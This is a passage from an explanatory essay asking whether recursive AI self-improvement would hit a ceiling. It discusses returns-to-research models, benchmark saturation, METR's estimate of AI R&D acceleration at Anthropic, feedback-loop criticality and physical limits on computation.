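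Automating research would help least with chips, because AI can help design them but factories still have to make them. Automated researchers would also need a lot of computing power. As long as they were transformers, running more of them would increase demand for chips that suit transformers, making it even harder for a rival kind of model that needed different chips to compete.

### Many laboratories or one lineage?

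Suppose 20 laboratories each have a 5% chance of trying a design that leads to a higher peak. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one tries it is 64%. If they work in groups of four, as Jones's description suggests, and each group independently picks one idea for all its members to pursue, the chance falls to 23%. If one self-improving system replaces all 20 laboratories and its copies always make the same choice, the chance falls to 5%.

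Copies in a single lineage could try different approaches, keep weaker designs in an archive, and share every result, while competing companies keep many of their failures secret. The copies could also spend a year on a design that was temporarily worse, whereas a company that did this might lose its customers. But copies of one model may share blind spots that different instructions don't remove. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether groups of identical models can gain the benefits that human groups get from members with different skills.

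Competition between laboratories at least gives people with unpopular ideas more than one possible source of money. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion from backers including Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, as Oreskovic (2026) reports in Fortune. That is a lot for a new company, but Dubach estimates that OpenAI spent at least $500 million on each major training run for a single model, so AMI Labs could pay for about two such runs. Alternatives to the transformer can therefore get a serious test, but far fewer attempts than the transformer has had.

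The history of neural networks is evidence for having many separate groups, including some outside AI. The companies that developed GPUs were competing to sell better graphics and didn't need to believe in neural networks. If a single lineage had controlled all computing in 1985 and judged chips by how well they ran the best AI programs of the time, it would probably have built faster machines for Lisp.

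## Would a ceiling show in measurements of AI progress, and is there one?

A ceiling should eventually reduce how much each year's research achieves, whether many laboratories or a single lineage of AI systems does the work. Researchers have tried to measure this, both to see whether AI progress is slowing and to find the point at which AI would start to drive its own progress. To interpret their results, we need a simple model of how research improves software.

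### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning how much ability it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let I be all the research done on it so far. A common model is

S = I^r

where the returns parameter r is the number of times S doubles when I doubles. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much research to double S. Ideas get harder to find whatever the value of r. After 100 units of research, one more unit raises S by about r percent, and after 1,000 units it raises S by only a tenth of that.

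Now suppose AI systems do the research, so the rate at which they add to I is proportional to S. If S and I both start at 1, and software of quality 1 adds one unit of research per period, S grows like this:

| Periods | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 4.5 | 64 |
| 1.9 | 1.95 | 6.7 | 8,000 |

With r = 0.5, S grows in a straight line forever, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. With r = 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes 0.69 periods. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 20% less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after two periods. No real system can grow to infinity, so some limit would have to take effect first.

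Diminishing returns alone therefore do not produce a ceiling. Even with r = 0.1, S eventually passes every level, but it grows so slowly that anyone watching would think it had stopped. It takes about 570 periods to double and about another 290,000 to double again.

The threshold of 1 also depends on research input growing in proportion to S. Input may grow more slowly if the supply of chips stays fixed, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as ideas. If input grew only with the square root of S, r would have to reach 2 before growth became exponential.

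The formula describes a smooth curve with no valleys, so it can't produce a local maximum. In the row of six designs, the program at 8 could keep inspecting its neighbours forever. This would keep raising I while S stayed the same, so r measured over that stretch would be zero.

### Telling the causes of a stall apart

A record of progress rarely shows which of the five reasons for stopping applies, but experiments on the stalled system can. The main candidates respond differently to three kinds of help:

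| Cause | Progress before the stall | More computing power | A new method | A fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local maximum | May be fast until the last step | Helps if it carries the search across the valley | Helps if it brings a better design within reach | May end on a higher or lower peak |
| Absolute limit | Usually slows as the limit approaches | No help | No help | Ends no higher |
| Diminishing returns | Slows gradually and need not stop | Brings smaller and smaller gains | May raise the whole curve | Repeats old work, then slows again |
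| Resource shortage | Slows while known improvements wait | Restarts progress if computing power is the scarce resource | Helps if it uses less of that resource | Meets the same shortage |

If the evaluator is at fault, an independent test will show it, as the competition score did for the agents that trained Nemotron.

Restarting a self-improving system is especially useful for telling a local maximum from an absolute limit. Suppose ten copies of a system start from different designs and stall at scores between 61 and 88. The copy at 61 has not reached an absolute limit, because another copy did better with the same resources. If all ten stall at 88, an absolute limit becomes more likely, but the copies may have stalled for a shared reason, such as the same training data or underlying model.

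This test is most expensive at the largest scale, because a developer would have to pay for several full training runs from different starting points. Experiments with self-rewriting agents have been much smaller, but most ended before anyone could tell whether the agents had stalled.

### When the test stops but the system doesn't

Scores on a benchmark can level off while the systems being tested keep improving. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of the academic test MMLU. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. But about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that doesn't cheat can't score much more than 93%.

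From GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 the score rose by less than 4 points. If 93.5% is the highest honest score, the shortfall fell from 7.1 points to 3.3, so the newer model avoided more than half of the older one's avoidable mistakes. The small gain makes progress look as if it is nearing a ceiling, but that ceiling is a limit of the test and isn't evidence of a limit in the models.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes a way around this problem, which is to put many benchmarks on one scale. Each model gets an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the model's expected score is

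1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. With α = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If ability then rises by one unit at a time, the score goes to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Ability is growing steadily, but the score looks as if it is running out of room. A harder benchmark would still register the later gains, so an index built from many benchmarks can follow a model past the point where any one of them saturates.

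Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the previous two years. The speedup began roughly when reasoning models appeared.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but a gain of ten index points may represent a much bigger improvement at one level than at another. Suppose the models released in four successive years score 1, 4, 9 and 16. Progress accelerates on this scale but is steady if we take the square roots, 1, 2, 3 and 4, even though both scales rank the models in the same order. The objection applies to every claim that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, including the claim that it has reached a plateau.

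Different measures can also disagree about whether there has been any progress at all. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and lower is better. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories use loss to decide when to pause. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

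| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's index score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, but the loss alone would have suggested that progress had stalled. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Among GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3, GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss but scored lower than o1 and o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

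In landscape terms, one kind of move still produced gains after another had stopped. We would see this if developers were escaping from a local maximum, but also if they had just left pretraining alone for a while, and we can't tell from the figures which happened.

### Estimating the returns parameter

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way to estimate r from past progress:

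r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought put r between 0.4 and 3.6 at the point when AI takes over AI research. They guessed that AI would then have about a 60% chance of making more than three years' worth of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of making more than ten years' worth.

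That range for r includes straight-line growth and a runaway explosion, so small errors in the method could change the conclusion. Davidson examines one such error, which arises because many algorithms help more at larger scales. In an example with made-up numbers, a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each token, saves about 10% in small training runs but makes large ones four times as efficient. Developers have been increasing their computing power quickly, so their older discoveries look better each year. A self-improving system with a fixed supply of chips would not get this benefit.

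Davidson's other illustrative figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match that model. The new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company trains them with the 10^25 operations it used in 2025, the old algorithms need only 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, so the gain at that fixed scale is 2.5 times. If research input tripled over the same period, r is 1.1 by the first calculation, which implies an explosion, and 0.83 by the second, which implies a fizzle.

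Davidson expects the actual correction to be small, because he guesses that companies measure their algorithms every few months, before they have increased their training runs by much. This is plausible, but only the companies have the data to check it, and he asks them to publish that data. A more serious weakness is that r is an average over the past. It can fall as software approaches its limits, or drop to zero at a local maximum, and this kind of calculation cannot show when that will happen.

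### How much of the progress is software?

A system that can't get more chips has to rely on better software. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in AI capabilities came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of the computing power used had usually been too high. If these figures are right, a shortage of chips for the largest training runs would slow progress less than outsiders thought. McCandlish still calls computing power an important foundation for AI research and development.

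The word "most" allows exceptions, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its biggest models having used more than 10^26 operations. Those may be the models that matter most for the frontier.

Progress labeled "algorithmic" also includes better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better models reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. A self-improving system can rewrite its own training code but may depend on the outside world for new data, so much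 of this progress may be harder to automate than changes to code.

Multiplying the two factors gives an efficiency improvement of about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Part of the difference may come from the scale effect Davidson describes, since Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model. Their experiment also left out reinforcement learning and everything companies keep secret.

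### When does one gain pay for the next?

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* expresses the condition for a self-sustaining loop as a number that researchers could in principle measure:

R = χa / σ

Here *a* measures how strongly an improvement in AI research ability raises the productivity of further research. χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. σ (sigma) measures how quickly further progress gets harder. R works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If R is above 1, a small gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and if R is below 1, the gain's effects die away.

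The paper works through cases in which ability x runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current research paradigm. Progress gets harder at the rate σ = 2/(1 − x), while χ rises from 0.5 towards 1 as AI takes over more of the work. With a = 3, R starts at 0.75. It rises to about 1.05 at x = 0.22 because AI is doing more of the research, then falls to 0.74 at x = 0.5 because the remaining problems are much harder. The loop therefore amplifies itself for a while but stops doing so well below the ceiling.

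The paper sets human-level AI at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8, purely for illustration, and assumes that without feedback the first would take 24 years:

| Feedback a | Years to human level | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

With a = 0.5, R never reaches 1, yet superintelligence still arrives about 22 years early, so faster progress is weak evidence that a loop can sustain itself. A loop that has just crossed the threshold amplifies itself slowly at first, so slow progress is also weak evidence that it can't.

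In this model, more computing power speeds up research but leaves R unchanged unless it also strengthens the feedback. The delay before an improvement reaches the next generation of research tools also limits how quickly the effect of an early advantage can grow. If the delay is six months and R is 1.5, that effect takes at least about ten months to double, however many chips the researchers have.

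Laboratories can also form a self-sustaining loop together even if none could alone. Suppose three laboratories each have an internal R of 0.6, and a gain at one raises research at each of the others with a strength of 0.25. The R of the whole network is then 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1. A laboratory might therefore seem to stall when it stops learning from its competitors, even though its own methods have not changed.

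The main objection is that nobody has direct estimates of a, of how χ grows, or of how fast advancing the frontier gets harder. The years in the table follow from values chosen to produce different outcomes. The ceiling at x = 1 is also an assumption, which the paper treats as the limit of one research paradigm that a new architecture or training method could raise. This makes the ceiling similar to a local maximum, since progress resumes only if someone finds a new approach, but the model doesn't explain how anyone would find one.

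Nathan Lambert doubts that success on single measures will carry over to a leading model, which amounts to predicting that χ will stay low. Lambert expects AI to speed up its own development without runaway improvement, and calls this "lossy self-improvement." Under this forecast, progress would continue, but with friction and diminishing returns. The forecast would be wrong if AI systems became as good at integrating many changes as they are at testing one.

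### Progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether progress is slowing comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

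The calculation behind this compares growth rates on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. METR also saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would block progress in the next 12 months, although it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

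A nearby ceiling would normally slow progress, so these figures are evidence against diminishing returns severe enough to stop Anthropic's progress soon. They are weaker evidence against a local maximum, because progress towards one can be fast until the last step.

The estimate is also fragile. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The amount of acceleration therefore depends on the scale, which is the problem Lewis describes. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look bigger. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models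 About Twice as Fast* (2026), the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this a very uncertain judgement. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

In a poll, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive, while the company's progress only doubled. METR treated the poll as very loose evidence, but if it is even roughly right, most of the extra work is not turning into better models. Brinsa points out that an experiment an AI can set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping. This looks like both a resource shortage and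 diminishing returns, and more chips would help with at least the shortage.

### Is the loop still too weak?

In September 2026, two months before METR's report, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On the simplest reading, each gain leads to another between a tenth and a fifth as large. A gain of one point would then bring at most 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25 points in total. Progress would continue as long as people kept making gains of their own, but the feedback would add at most a quarter to those gains.

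Much of Naam's case rests on a gap between AI performance on benchmarks and in real research. OpenAI sorted its own research tasks by how long they would take a person. Without human help, its models finished 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. On METR's coding benchmark, the corresponding length for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was three hours, and a rule of thumb based on the Epoch index gives about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Naam also cites a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks but completed none of them autonomously.

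Researchers choose which tasks to give a model, and they probably give a better model harder ones. If they do, the success rate can stay flat while the model improves. So although OpenAI's results for July were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year, progress may not have plateaued.

The best objection to Naam is that a feedback loop doesn't require autonomy. METR found that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, and an assistant that saves a researcher three hours a day strengthens the loop even if it never finishes a project alone. Naam's evidence is also older than METR's. OpenAI's data ended in July, and between July and October Anthropic finished training three of the internal models that METR studied.

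The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because METR measured the speed of progress while Naam estimated whether it can sustain itself. In the criticality model, a loop can greatly speed up progress even if R stays below 1. Nobody has published the measurement needed to find out whether R is above 1. Researchers would have to follow several generations of AI systems, with human effort and computing power held constant, and see whether each gain in research ability produces a bigger gain in the next.

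### How far away are the absolute limits?

Some software is already close to a provable limit. A program that sorts 1,000 items by comparing two at a time needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, because it has to distinguish every possible order. A method used since the 1940s needs at most 8,977. A self-improving program that started with this method could reduce its worst case by only about 5%, however intelligent it became, unless it found a way to sort without comparing pairs.

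No one has proved a comparable limit for learning or research. Marcus Hutter, who devised the idealised agent AIXI, argued in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that intelligence has an upper bound under his definition, because no agent can score higher than AIXI. But a bounded score can leave enormous room for improvement. On a scale from 0 to 1, moving from 0.98 to 0.99 could require an agent to solve half the problems it still gets wrong.

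Hutter also separated intelligence from speed. If a whole simulated society ran a million times faster, its members would notice no change in one another, but the outside world would seem almost frozen. Such a speed explosion needs hardware, which has physical limits, as Yampolskiy also stresses. Seth Lloyd calculated in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. A leading AI chip from 2022 performs about 10^15.

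Energy sets a tighter limit. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, a bound that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. The same chip uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation, over 200 million times as much. The real gap is smaller because an operation erases many bits, but if it erases 1,000, chips could still become more than 200,000 times as efficient before reaching Landauer's limit. Engineers may run into problems with heat, materials or cost long before that.

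Davidson and Houlden guessed, partly from a comparison with the human brain, that software efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI takes over AI research. At Epoch's rate of sixfold a year, that would be about 8 to 21 years of progress. The main objection is that the guess depends on how much better than a brain a learning system could be, and nobody has a theory that predicts this.

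The human brain shows that current software is not at the limit. Naam notes that even the most powerful models need far more training data than people do. A design that learns from less is therefore physically possible. If AI progress stopped in the next few years, an absolute limit on intelligence would be one of the least likely explanations.

### What a smooth trend leaves open

After METR's report, the blogger thezvi observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Extrapolation has a good record in AI, and people who predicted an imminent plateau have often been wrong. But a trend records only the designs that developers have reached, so it gives no information about the width of any valley still ahead of them.

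A smooth trend can also be the sum of gains from methods that each stop working. Suppose one method adds 10 points in a year and then nothing more, a second adds 10 points the following year, and a third adds 10 the year after. The total rises steadily from 0 to 30, and it looks the same whether or not a fourth method exists. This partly matches the history of reinforcement learning, a different kind of training that kept the index rising while the loss stayed flat.

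Past success makes an early trap less likely, but by less than one might expect. Suppose a system has the same chance of getting stuck in every generation and has avoided it for 20 generations. The chance per generation could still be as high as 14%, because a system with that risk would get through 20 generations about 5% of the time. At 14%, it would more likely than not get stuck within the next five generations. The risk may also rise over time, since a system that uses up the easy improvements first may face wider valleys later.

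The share of attempted changes that succeed may give an earlier warning than the score. AM, for example, was still producing new concepts when the share of good ones fell sharply. An AI company could track how many of its experiments lead to a change it keeps, and whether the successful ones come from many kinds of change or a few. This would not detect every trap, since the program in the row of six designs succeeds in every search until its last.
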